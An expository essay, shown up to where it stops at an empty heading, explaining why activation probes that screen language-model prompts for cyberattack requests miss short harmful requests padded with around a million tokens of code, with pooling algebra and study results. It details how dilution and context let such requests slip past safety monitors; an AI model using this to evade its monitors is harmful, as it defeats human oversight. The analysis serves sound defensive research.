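# Why activation probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

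## How an activation probe scores a prompt

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and scores the text for some property, such as whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. Developers train the probe without changing the language model. The method goes back to 2016, when Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the inner layers of image-recognition networks to find out what information each layer held.

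*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an example of the harmful requests that Google DeepMind wants its probes to catch. The question asks how to slip hostile commands into a website's database. Alone, it is a dozen or so tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an ordinary probe will usually flag it. If a user pastes several code repositories after it, so that the prompt approaches a million tokens, the same probe with the same settings will almost certainly miss it. The simplest probe in the study missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

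### From tokens to a decision

The language model splits the prompt into n tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the token's activation, with d numbers (often several thousand). Many probes use a single layer. Kramár and colleagues use the one halfway up the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared layers by cross-validation and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Below, x_j denotes the activation of token j at the chosen layer.

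The probe then turns each activation into one number, the token score s_j. In a linear probe this is a weighted sum,

s_j = w · x_j

where the weight vector w holds d learned numbers, the same for every token. Geometrically w is a direction in the space of activations, and s_j measures how far x_j lies along it. A higher score means a more suspicious token. Some probes put a small neural network g in front of the weighted sum, so that s_j = w · g(x_j). In the Gemini study g has two layers of width 100. It lets the score depend on combinations of features that no single direction captures, but it works on one activation at a time and so brings in nothing from neighbouring tokens.

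At this point the probe has n scores and needs one. The rule that combines them is the pooling rule, and its result is the pooled score f. The mean probe gives every token equal weight:

f_mean = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

The last-token probe uses only the activation at the end of the prompt:

f_last = s_n

If a five-token prompt has token scores 0.1, 0.3, 2.9, 2.2 and −0.5, the mean is 5.0 / 5 = 1.0 and the last-token score is −0.5, so the two rules can give opposite results for the same prompt. In practice, each probe would learn its own w. Other probes use the highest token score or, in the case of attention probes, an average whose weights are learned.

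A linear mean probe gives a prompt the same score whether it scores each token and averages the scores or averages the activations and scores the result, because (w · x_1 + … + w · x_n)/n = w · (x_1 + … + x_n)/n. In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues average the activations first, which reduces each training prompt to a single vector. The order does matter when a nonlinear function g is applied between activation and score, and Kramár and colleagues score each token first and then average.

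The last-token probe uses only the final token's activation. Each activation in a language model depends on the tokens before it, so the final one can in principle summarise the whole prompt. To encourage such a summary, the Anthropic study appends a question about whether the input contains harmful biological information, and applies its probe to the activation at the end of this suffix.

In the last step, the system flags the prompt if f exceeds a threshold τ. It can then refuse the prompt or send it on for closer inspection. Kramár and colleagues apply the threshold to a probability instead. They add a learned constant b to f and apply the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, a threshold on this probability is equivalent to a threshold on f. The developers fix the threshold before deployment,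 and it does not depend on n.

### One label for the whole prompt

To train a probe, developers collect prompts, label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0), and adjust w and b, along with the parameters of g if there is one, until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. They usually measure the mismatch with the cross-entropy loss. If the probe assigns a prompt probability p = σ(f + b), the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The main training mixture in the Gemini study was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks.

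The label belongs to the prompt as a whole. Nobody marks the tokens that made it harmful, and for the mean probe the consequence is easy to derive. Differentiate the loss with respect to one token score and the result is

(p − label) / n

which contains no j. Every token in the prompt gets the same push. If a ten-token attack currently has p = 0.6, training pushes each of its ten scores upward with strength 0.04, and "how" and "do" get as much of it as "injection". What rescues the method is the rest of the training set. Words like "how" turn up in harmless prompts too, where the push goes the other way, and over many prompts these pushes tend to cancel, while those on the features peculiar to attacks add up. But the loss constrains the token scores only through their average. A probe can fit short prompts very well while it gives harmless tokens scores that are somewhat too high or too low,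 provided the harmful tokens make up enough of each attack to carry the average over the threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a more severe version of the problem. Its probe has to give a verdict at every token while the model is still writing its answer, but its labels, too, describe only the complete exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless passage, after which only one turns harmful. The harmful exchange is labelled 1 and the other 0, so an ordinary loss applied at every token pushes the prediction throughout the shared passage towards 0.5, even though nothing in that passage is harmful.

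The average can also include tokens with no content. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on short user messages and found that the chat template's formatting markers, which were identical in both classes, made up 53% of the tokens in a training row and diluted the pooled signal. They could remove the markers from the pool because template markers are easy to recognise, but there is no comparable list of the harmless tokens in a codebase.

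Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier on labelled collections whose individual members have no labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to probes by treating a statement as a collection of token activations, and in most of its comparisons this works better than a classifier trained on the last token alone. The probes there distinguish true from false single statements, so the result supports looking beyond the last token but provides little evidence about long prompts.

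### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A probe's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both rates are per input, so a harmless million-token prompt that triggers the probe at one spot counts as one false alarm, the same as a harmless ten-token prompt that triggers it.

Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the pooled scores 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and five harmless ones 0.7, −0.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −2.1. With a threshold of 0, it misses one of the four harmful prompts (25%) and raises a false alarm on one of the five harmless ones (20%). Raising the threshold to 1.0 eliminates the false alarm but increases the miss rate to 50%.

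AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The four harmful and five harmless prompts in the example form 20 pairs. The two highest harmful scores are above all five harmless scores, the third is above four and the last is above three, so the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs and the AUROC is 0.85. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to a perfect ranking.

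AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while a deployed probe stops working. If longer inputs lowered all nine scores by 2.5, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but the probe would miss every positive case at the old threshold of 0. AUROC also gives equal weight to false-alarm rates that no developer would use. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 flags per million harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.95 for their best probe on development data, but on their test data it detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The two figures come from different datasets and so do not describe the same curve, but the second is closer to what a user of the system would notice. For the same reason, the first Anthropic study replaces ordinary AUROC with a version that concentrates on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

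### Why developers want probes, and why they train them on short prompts

The alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads and classifies every prompt. This works well, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the running cost. A probe adds much less, because the main model already computes the activations to answer the prompt, and the probe only has to take a weighted sum of them for each token. The same researchers give 0.1% of the main model's running cost as an illustrative figure for a probe and keep the true figure confidential. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion for one pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter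 model. A developer can therefore run the probe on all traffic. Anthropic does this in its system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their training prompts, and the samples they print are a sentence or two long, such as a complaint about negligence on a construction site or a quarrel over where to have dinner. In the Gemini study, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attacks, all under 10,000 tokens, and the team left long prompts out of the main training mixture because of the computing and engineering they require. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) observe in *LongGuard* that developers also train and test safety guardrails (separate language models that screen inputs and outputs) almost exclusively on short text.

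People often send prompts much longer than the ones the probe was trained on. A programmer may submit an entire repository, a lawyer may submit a bundle of contracts, and a conversation that began with one line can go on for hours. Some jailbreaks work by spreading a harmful request over a very long prompt.

### What changes when the prompt grows

A distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs a classifier was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. The inputs may differ in topic, language or style. Here they differ in length, which changes two things in the formulas above.

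A longer prompt increases n, the number of tokens the pooling rule combines. The mean probe divides by n, so a fixed harmful passage contributes less to f_mean as the amount of harmless text around it grows. This would happen even if every activation stayed the same.

A longer prompt also changes the activations themselves, because a token's activation depends on the tokens that precede it. The word "injection" has a different activation in a bare question than after 900,000 tokens of code. If the extra context moves the activation by a vector Δ, the token's score from a linear probe with weights w changes by w · Δ. A small Δ along w may therefore be enough to move the score across the threshold, while even a large Δ perpendicular to w doesn't change it.

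The position of the harmful passage helps separate the two effects. Most language models process text in one direction, so later tokens cannot alter earlier activations. If the SQL question comes before the code, its activations are the same as if it had come alone, and only n changes for the mean probe. If the code comes first, both the question's activations and n change. The last-token probe's formula does not include n, so its score depends entirely on what the final activation has retained. Kramár and colleagues built long attacks with the request at the start, at the end and just before the final repository, so their set includes both orders.

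Chen and colleagues separated the effect of diluting unsafe text from the other effects of length, though they tested guardrails that are complete language models, not probes. They placed short unsafe texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. The average miss rate across the guardrails rose from 24% to 75%. When they instead filled the same length with copies of the unsafe text, so that its share did not fall, the miss rate rose from 15% to 33%. Most of the increase in the first test thus came from the shrinking share of unsafe text. The remaining increase was still substantial, and the researchers link it to limits of the context window and unfamiliar token positions, among other things.

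Several groups have measured how far activations move with context. *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) tracked the hidden states of small Llama models as context accumulated over successive rounds and found that their drift levelled off after five to seven rounds. By one measure, irrelevant context produced nearly as much drift as relevant context (0.198 against 0.212 for the 8-billion-parameter model). These figures give the size of the drift, not how much of it lies along any probe's w. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested the effect on a probe more directly by fitting one to words presented alone and applying it to words in running text. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. As context built up in the activations, it dropped well below that of a probe fitted to words in context.

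Surrounding text can even reverse a probe's scores. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) describes a linear classifier that separated factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 when nothing else was in the prompt. After a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day", the classifier scored the false answers as more factual. Adding such exchanges to the training data did not solve the problem, because scores still flipped in role-played conversations about consciousness or chakras. They flipped for answers on the conversation's topic, while scores for answers to general science questions stayed roughly steady. An unrelated question inside a codebase is probably more like the general science questions than the role-play, so an outright reversal would be unlikely there, but an attacker is free to choose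 the surrounding text.

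## What happened when short-trained probes read million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that could flag requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose this domain partly because it is hard. A request to break into a database resembles a request to protect one, and both resemble everyday programming questions, so a probe that catches attacks can easily obstruct many honest programmers. The team trained its probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and then tested the probes on prompts of around a million tokens.

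### How the team built the test

The harmless long prompts started as real coding requests from users, with personal information removed. For each request, the team had Gemini recall several related GitHub repositories, kept those with permissive licences, and added their code before or after the request until the prompt nearly filled the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). The prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and none exceeds 1,040,000.

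The team built the long attacks with a similar procedure, placing a harmful cybersecurity request at the start of the code, at the end or just before the last repository. They began with 2,147 such prompts but discarded 1,711 because the requests matched ones in the short training data. Memorising the training attacks would therefore not have helped a probe on the remaining 436.

The team also chose a threshold for each probe on a separate validation set, by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. For the mean and attention probes, the validation set, like the training set, contained no long prompts, so neither the probe nor its threshold was fitted to the lengths it would later be tested on. A developer who has only short labelled examples is in the same position.

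How well a trained probe works depends partly on the random values its parameters start from. For each probe type, the team trained 100 probes from different starting values (seeds) and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

### The mean and attention probes on long prompts

The mean probe in this test is linear. The attention probe uses a small neural network before computing its scores. It then computes several averages with learned weights in parallel, one for each "head", and adds them up. The table gives the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report for both.

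| Test prompts | Error counted | Mean probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | missed | 13.69% | 9.98% |
| Long attacks | missed | 99.13% | 87.88% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | missed | 63.32% | 35.91% |
| Short attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | missed | 70.48% | 2.40% |
| Short attacks that Gemini rewrote as narratives | missed | 47.56% | 43.39% |
| Short harmless coding prompts | flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% |
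| Long harmless coding prompts | flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The two probes perform similarly on short attacks, and either might seem good enough for a first filter. Both fail on long attacks, though the attention probe does somewhat better, missing seven in eight.

Both probes' false-alarm rates fell on long prompts. The team drew the long and short harmless requests from the same test set, so the rates are fairly comparable. A developer who tracked only false alarms would have concluded that both probes worked better on long inputs, when they had nearly stopped flagging those inputs.

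The mean probe struggled with long attacks and also missed most of the jailbroken and multi-turn ones, so it seems to have been fragile in general. The attention probe caught almost all the jailbroken attacks, but it did far worse on the long attacks than on any other set in the table.

The team also repeated the evaluation with a weighting that counted misses less heavily, which led to higher thresholds for flagging a prompt. The mean probe then missed every long attack and the attention probe missed 92.21% of them, while their miss rates on short attacks rose to 29.93% and 19.49%, respectively. Neither probe raised a false alarm on the long harmless prompts. The failure on long attacks therefore does not depend on the first choice of weights. However, both weightings favour few false alarms, and the results don't show what a much lower threshold would have done.

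### How many long attacks the figures rest on

An appendix table lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but the published miss rates can't have been calculated from that many prompts. The attention probe's published rate is 87.88%, but missing 1,509 of 1,718 prompts would give 87.83% and missing 1,510 would give 87.89%. The table seems to count the prompts before overlapping requests were removed, since its test and validation figures add up to exactly 2,147.

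After the removal, at most 436 prompts were available. The only test-set size up to 436 that gives miss rates of both 87.88% and 99.13% is 231, with 203 and 229 misses. The other short-trained probes in the main results table also have long-attack miss rates that are multiples of 1/231, to the precision given. The test therefore probably used 231 long attacks, though this is inferred from rounded percentages. The short-attack rates likewise fit 431 prompts, not the 918 in the appendix.

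The test set of long attacks is smaller, which makes its rates less certain, but not by enough to matter here. For the 231 long prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 96.9% to 99.8% for the mean probe and 83.0% to 91.5% for the attention probe. For the 431 short prompts, the intervals are 10.8% to 17.3% and 7.5% to 13.2%, respectively. I calculated these using Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 0 or 1, and treated the prompts as independent. If the team used one request in several positions, the true intervals for long attacks are wider, but they would have to be much wider to overlap with those for short attacks.

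On long prompts, a flag from the mean probe was weak evidence of an attack. The probe flagged 2 of the 231 attacks and about 4 of the 812 harmless prompts. If those six flags had fallen at random among all 1,043 prompts, at least two would have landed on attacks about 40% of the time. The attention probe flagged 28 attacks and no harmless prompts, so its scores must still have carried some information about which long prompts were harmful, even though most of the attacks scored below the threshold.

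Such confidence intervals describe a single trained probe and don't include the variation between seeds. Kramár and colleagues also computed the weighted test error for all 100 seeds, which gives some idea of that variation. The best mean probe had an error of 0.061, barely lower than the chosen probe's 0.062. The best attention probe had an error of 0.018, about half the chosen probe's 0.035.

That second difference is large enough that some attention probes trained without long prompts were probably much better at detecting attacks in them than the chosen probe was. The weighted error counts the five attack sets equally, and the long attacks contribute about half of the chosen probe's total misses. Another seed could hardly halve the error without catching many more long attacks, since it would otherwise need to be almost perfect on everything else. The team could not identify these better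 probes from its short validation data. The mean probe shows no comparable variation, which points to a problem in the averaging itself.

### Whether better training would have helped

The mean probe may have been worse than it needed to be. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues trained their probe types on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open-weight model, for tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, such as judging whether a statement is true or sorting news stories by subject. Across the nine datasets they tabulate, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81. Ordinary logistic regression, also a linear classifier, had 0.95 in earlier work on the same model.

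The deficit varied by dataset. The linear probe scored 0.97 on technology news, where logistic regression scored 0.96, but only 0.67 on a dataset about virtue ethics, where logistic regression scored 0.99. The researchers attribute the shortfall to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten or a hundred times as many parameters. If the same settings also hurt the linear probe's performance in the cyberattack test, a well-trained mean probe would have missed fewer than 13.69% of the short attacks.

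Changing the training alone probably would not have fixed the failures on long prompts. The study also includes a linear probe with the same mean-based training that, in use, smooths the token scores and takes the highest value. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it raised far more false alarms. So the training, whatever its flaws, still produced weights that responded to the harmful passages. The 99% miss rate arose when the probe averaged those responses with the scores from the rest of the prompt.

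An earlier study also supports this. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to detect attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. They used about 70,000 prompts, some 22 times as many as the Gemini team, so a shortage of examples is less likely to explain their results. They state that dilution makes mean probes do worse on long inputs. In their tests, the mean probe did worse than the smallest language-model classifier they tried, which costs 0.6% as much to run as the main model. A probe trained the same way but used with a different pooling rule did better than a classifier that costs 2% as much as the main model.

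The Anthropic comparison isolates the effect of the pooling rule quite well but is less informative about length. The test mixed about 4,000 dangerous questions, disguised in various ways, with 2,500 inputs from people who had tried to break an earlier safeguard. The reported scores combine all of these inputs, so they don't show how much of the mean probe's deficit came from the long ones. The Gemini study measured the effect of length directly.

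In the Gemma appendix, the attention probe had the highest median AUROC of all the probe types, 0.98, though only by a small margin. The training and test examples in those datasets come from the same distribution, with no shift in length. Someone choosing a probe from an ordinary benchmark like this would therefore have picked the type that missed 88% of the long attacks.

### Two missing comparisons

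Unlike the linear mean probe, the attention probe passes activations through a neural network and averages the results with learned weights. Testing a probe that used the network but took a plain average would show which of these accounts for the 11-point difference on long attacks. Kramár and colleagues define such a probe and name it as a baseline in their introduction, but their main results table omits it.

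The table has no last-token probe either. The nearest substitute is *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026), an audit of a detector called kNNGuard. One part of kNNGuard stores the last-token activations of 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable example prompts, then scores a new prompt by the labels of the 13 stored examples closest to it. This part trains no classifier, but in the basic version every example is at most 256 tokens long, so the detector depends on short prompts much as a short-trained probe does.

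Ronchetti tested this on a content-moderation dataset with inputs of up to 6,459 tokens. With Qwen3.5-4B as the underlying model, AUROC fell from 0.78 on inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.74 on those of up to 1,000, and to 0.59 on longer ones. With Gemma-4-E4B-it, it fell from 0.71 to 0.63 and then to 0.52, which is close to guessing. On the longer inputs, the probes had largely stopped ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones, and a new threshold would not fix that.

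A trained last-token probe might hold up better or worse than a comparison with 100 stored examples, but the audit makes it risky to assume that reading only the final token avoids the problem. The audit also found serious losses on prompts less than a hundredth the length of the Gemini prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested attacks of under 10,000 tokens and attacks padded to near the model's limit, with nothing in between, so their figures don't show where the mean probe starts to fail.

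### Length, content and position

The long prompts are almost entirely source code, so they differ from the training prompts in content as well as length. Probes can fail on unfamiliar content even when the text is short. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs were over 98% accurate on data like their training data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on data from elsewhere. To separate the effects of length and content in the Gemini test, one would want the same attacks surrounded by a few hundred tokens of code and by a million tokens of something else, but the published test sets include neither.

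Some evidence suggests that the code was not the main obstacle. Short-trained probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage missed fewer than 8% of the same long attacks, some with many false alarms and some with few, so the surrounding code had not made the requests unrecognisable. The team may also have matched the repositories to the harmful requests, as it did for the harmless ones. If so, part of the padding was security-related code, which should have raised the average score and made the attacks easier to flag.

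The prompts are also artificial. A real attacker with a short question has little reason to paste several repositories around it, except to defeat a probe. In other long inputs the harm may be spread throughout, as when someone uploads malware source code and asks for improvements. Averaging might work much better on those inputs. The results apply most directly to a short harmful request in a great deal of harmless text, and to cyberattacks, the only subject on which the team tested long prompts.

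The published rates combine the three positions of the harmful request, so all 28 attacks the attention probe caught could have had the request in the same place. The lack of a breakdown matters less for the mean probe. It caught only 2 of 231 attacks, so it must have missed nearly all of them in every position, unless one position was very rare. That includes attacks with the request at the start, where the code that follows doesn't change the request's activations and affects only the average.

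## Why averages lose a short harmful passage

Simple algebra shows how quickly a mean probe stops detecting a harmful passage as the harmless text around it gets longer. It also shows why an attention probe's learned weights delay this failure but rarely prevented it on the long Gemini attacks.

### A fixed passage in a growing prompt

Suppose a prompt of n tokens contains k harmful ones. Each harmful token has the score a, and each of the other n − k tokens has a lower score b (here a token score, not the constant that the Gemini team adds before its sigmoid). The mean is

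f_mean = (k·a + (n − k)·b) / n = b + k(a − b)/n

The first term does not depend on length. The second is everything the harmful passage contributes, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Suppose a hypothetical attack contains k = 40 harmful tokens that score a = 4 each, every other token in the prompt scores b = −0.5, and the probe's threshold is a mean score of 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the mean is 1.3, and the probe flags it. At 360 tokens the mean is exactly 0. At one million tokens it is −0.4998, almost the same as the −0.5 of a harmless prompt. The 40 harmful tokens still score 4 each, but they would have to score about 12,500 each to bring the mean back up to the threshold.

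The formula contains k and n only as the ratio k/n, so only the harmful share of the prompt matters. In the example, that share has to be at least one ninth. A long file of malware could reach it, but a one-line question in front of somebody's repositories is too short to do so.

As n grows, the score of every prompt approaches b, the average score of its padding. A mean probe can therefore miss attacks or, if b is above the threshold, flag nearly every long prompt, harmless or not. In the Gemini test, the code used as padding evidently scored below the threshold on average, since the mean probe flagged hardly any long prompts. The same averaging can explain why the probe's false-alarm rate was lower on long prompts than on short ones. A few security-related words may push a short harmless question over the threshold, but they are too few to do so in a prompt of a million tokens.

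### Whether a new threshold could help

In the invented example, lowering the threshold to −0.4999 would solve the problem. The harmful million-token prompt scores above that threshold, while harmless prompts score −0.5 at every length, so none of them would trigger it. This works only because every harmless token in the example has the same score.

Suppose instead that token scores vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of n scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The expected difference in mean score between an attack and a harmless prompt is k(a − b)/n, which shrinks faster than the standard deviation as n grows. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, therefore falls as 1/√n.

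Harmless prompts may also differ in their average score. A repository of network tools might average −0.4 and a collection of web-page templates −0.6. Adding more tokens of the same kind does not remove this difference, so the noise stops shrinking while the signal keeps falling as 1/n. The last column of the table adds this variation between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the token noise.

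| Prompt length | Attack minus harmless prompt | Signal-to-noise ratio, independent tokens | Signal-to-noise ratio, prompts also differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 18 | 12.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00018 | 0.18 | 0.0018 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 1.8 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate at that prompt length, the probe would catch about 30% of attacks. At a ratio of 0.18, the AUROC falls to 0.55, and the probe would catch only 1.6% of attacks while still flagging 1% of harmless prompts. At a ratio of 0.0018, the probe performs about as well as chance.

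If noise is independent across tokens, a new threshold could restore some detection at 10,000 tokens, and a harmful passage ten times as long would be as easy to detect in a prompt a hundred times as long. If prompts differ in their averages, the passage has to grow in proportion to the prompt to stay as easy to detect, and a threshold chosen for the longer length restores very little detection even at 10,000 tokens. The second assumption seems closer to real traffic, because codebases differ in subject and style. Neighbouring tokens are also unlikely to vary independently. If they vary together in short stretches, the ratio in the third column is smaller but still falls as 1/√n.

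The Gemini mean probe barely distinguished long attacks from long harmless prompts, as one would expect if the padding determined the score. Determining which kind of noise dominated would require the pooled scores, not just the error rates.

Summing the token scores instead of averaging them would not help either. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so for prompts of the same length it scales signal and noise equally and ranks the prompts in the same order.

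### The same loss in text embeddings

Since a linear mean probe in effect scores the average activation, research on averaged vectors applies to it quite directly. Search systems use such vectors, called embeddings, to represent a whole text. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat the embedding of a text as the average of the vectors of its m sentences, each of length 1. If D is the mean cosine distance between pairs of sentences, they prove that the average distance from the sentences to the embedding is

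1 − √(1 − D(m − 1)/m)

If ten sentences all say the same thing, D = 0 and the embedding matches each one exactly, while for ten completely unrelated sentences D = 1 and the average distance between the embedding and a sentence is 0.68. Real embedding models process the text as a whole instead of averaging separate sentences, so Gao and colleagues also tested the relation on groups of ten sentences from scientific papers. The more varied the group, the further its embedding was from its sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

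In their further experiments, variety of content was a better predictor than length of how closely embeddings crowd together. This is consistent with the dilution formula, in which padding an attack with copies of itself leaves the mean at a, however long the prompt becomes, whereas adding unrelated code moves the mean towards b.

But the theorem is about the average sentence, and a safety monitor has to detect a single unusual one. Suppose nine sentences are identical and a tenth is unrelated to them. The average distance from a sentence to the embedding is then only 0.09, but the tenth sentence's distance is 0.89. An embedding can therefore represent a text well on average and contain almost nothing of its one harmful sentence.

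### Attention weights shrink as well

An attention probe computes two numbers for each token. With y_j for the activation after the probe's small neural network, they are

r_j = q · y_j and s_j = v · y_j

where q and v are learned vectors. The token score s_j has the same role as before. The attention score r_j determines how much s_j counts, by way of the softmax function:

α_j = exp(r_j) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_n))

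f_attn = α_1·s_1 + α_2·s_2 + … + α_n·s_n

Each head of the probe has its own q and v and computes a weighted average, because the weights α_j are positive and add up to 1. If all attention scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and the head computes a plain mean.

Because of the exponential, a modest advantage in attention score becomes a large advantage in weight. Let the k harmful tokens have attention scores δ higher than all the others. Their combined weight is

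W = k·e^δ / (k·e^δ + n − k)

and the pooled score of a single head is b + W(a − b). With k = 20 and δ = 5, each harmful token weighs as much as 148 harmless ones. At n = 2,000 the harmful tokens hold 60% of the weight, although they make up 1% of the prompt. At one million they hold 0.3%, because the denominator contains a term for every harmless token and even very small terms add up.

With the earlier scores a = 4 and b = −0.5 and a threshold of 0, a probe catches the attack only if W is at least one ninth. For a prompt with 20 harmful tokens, W falls to one ninth at 160 harmless tokens with a plain mean and at about 23,700 with the attention probe, 148 times as many. The attention probe would therefore catch this attack at any length under 10,000 tokens, the limit for the short attacks in the Gemini study, but miss it at a million tokens.

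The advantage that gives the harmful tokens half the weight is

δ = ln((n − k)/k)

For k = 20, the required gap rises from 4.6 at 2,000 tokens to 10.8 at one million. This is a mild requirement compared with the score of 12,500 that the mean probe would need from each harmful token in the earlier example. An attention probe can meet it, and one that the Gemini team trained partly on long prompts caught nearly all the long attacks. The question is why training on short prompts produces a smaller gap.

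### Why short training stops too early

Once an attention probe classifies its training prompts well, a larger gap gains it almost nothing. If p is the probability the probe assigns to an attack, the cross-entropy loss pushes δ upward with a strength of

(1 − p) · W · (1 − W) · (a − b)

Two of these factors shrink as the probe improves. The factor 1 − p approaches zero as the probe becomes confident, and 1 − W approaches zero as the harmful tokens receive nearly all of the weight.

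In a 100-token attack with 20 harmful tokens and the same token scores as before, the push is 0.29 at δ = 0. At δ = 5, the harmful tokens hold 97% of the weight, the probability is 0.98 and the push is 0.002. Perfect attention would lower the loss on this prompt only from 0.020 to 0.018. But in a million-token prompt, the same 20 tokens would hold only 0.3% of the weight at δ = 5.

Longer training prompts require a larger gap. At 10,000 tokens, giving the harmful tokens half the weight takes a gap of 6.2. No attack in the short training set is longer than 10,000 tokens, so training on that set doesn't push the probe to learn a gap of 10.8. Training can also reduce the loss by raising a, the score of the harmful tokens, which helps on short prompts but is of little use once W is close to zero.

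The Gemini team used AdamW, which rescales the updates, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the parameters stop changing. The prompts the probe still gets wrong then mostly determine the direction of change, which may or may not widen the gap. This would fit the Gemini study, where attention probes varied widely between training runs and mean probes, which have no gap to learn, varied little.

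### What softmax theory adds

Language models use softmax weights in their own attention layers, and most of the theory concerns those. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, no token's weight can exceed

e^spread / n

where the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest score. Every weight must therefore approach zero as n grows. They go on to show that scores inside a transformer with a finite vocabulary always have such bounds.

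The bound on the weights follows from algebra alone, so it applies equally to a probe. The argument for bounded scores should carry over too, since the probe applies a continuous function to bounded activations. But the theorem describes what happens once a prompt is long enough, and with a large spread, that length can exceed any prompt a user could send. When Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two Gemma models, the spread averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other. At a spread of 5.7, a single token can hold at most 0.03% of the weight in a million-token prompt. The widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, which in principle would let one token hold 72% of the weight in a prompt of that length. These figures describe attention heads inside Gemma, and a probe's spread could be quite different.

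The researchers suggest that trained models keep the spread small because errors in the training labels discourage very large parameters, and because the gradient may vanish once attention is sharp. The vanishing gradient is the effect derived above for probes.

Their simplest experiment used a network much like an attention probe. It processed each item in a set separately, combined the items with a single softmax head and predicted a property of the largest item. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Larger sets also contain more items close to the maximum, which makes the largest item harder to pick out and explains part of the decline.

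Long prompts pose that difficulty for probes as well. The formula for W assumes that all harmless tokens have the same attention score, but a million tokens of code will include some that look suspicious. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that when m distracting tokens have attention scores within Δ of the target's, the target's weight is at most

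1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ))

If one harmless token in a thousand scores as high as the harmful ones, a million-token prompt contains about 1,000 such harmless tokens. Twenty harmful tokens then get at most 2% of the weight, however low the remaining tokens score. The harmful passage therefore has to stand out from the most suspicious-looking harmless code as well as from the typical token.

Bansal and colleagues also asked Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters to find a one-line bug in a code repository. They kept the same bug and varied the amount of code shown from 5 to 10,000 lines. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding code grew. This supports the general mechanism but doesn't predict any probe's miss rate, because a complete model has many layers and forms its queries from the text it reads, while a probe pools once with a q that never changes after training. If attention inside the model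 spreads out too, the activations that reach the probe may already have lost some of the signal.

### Widening the gap with length

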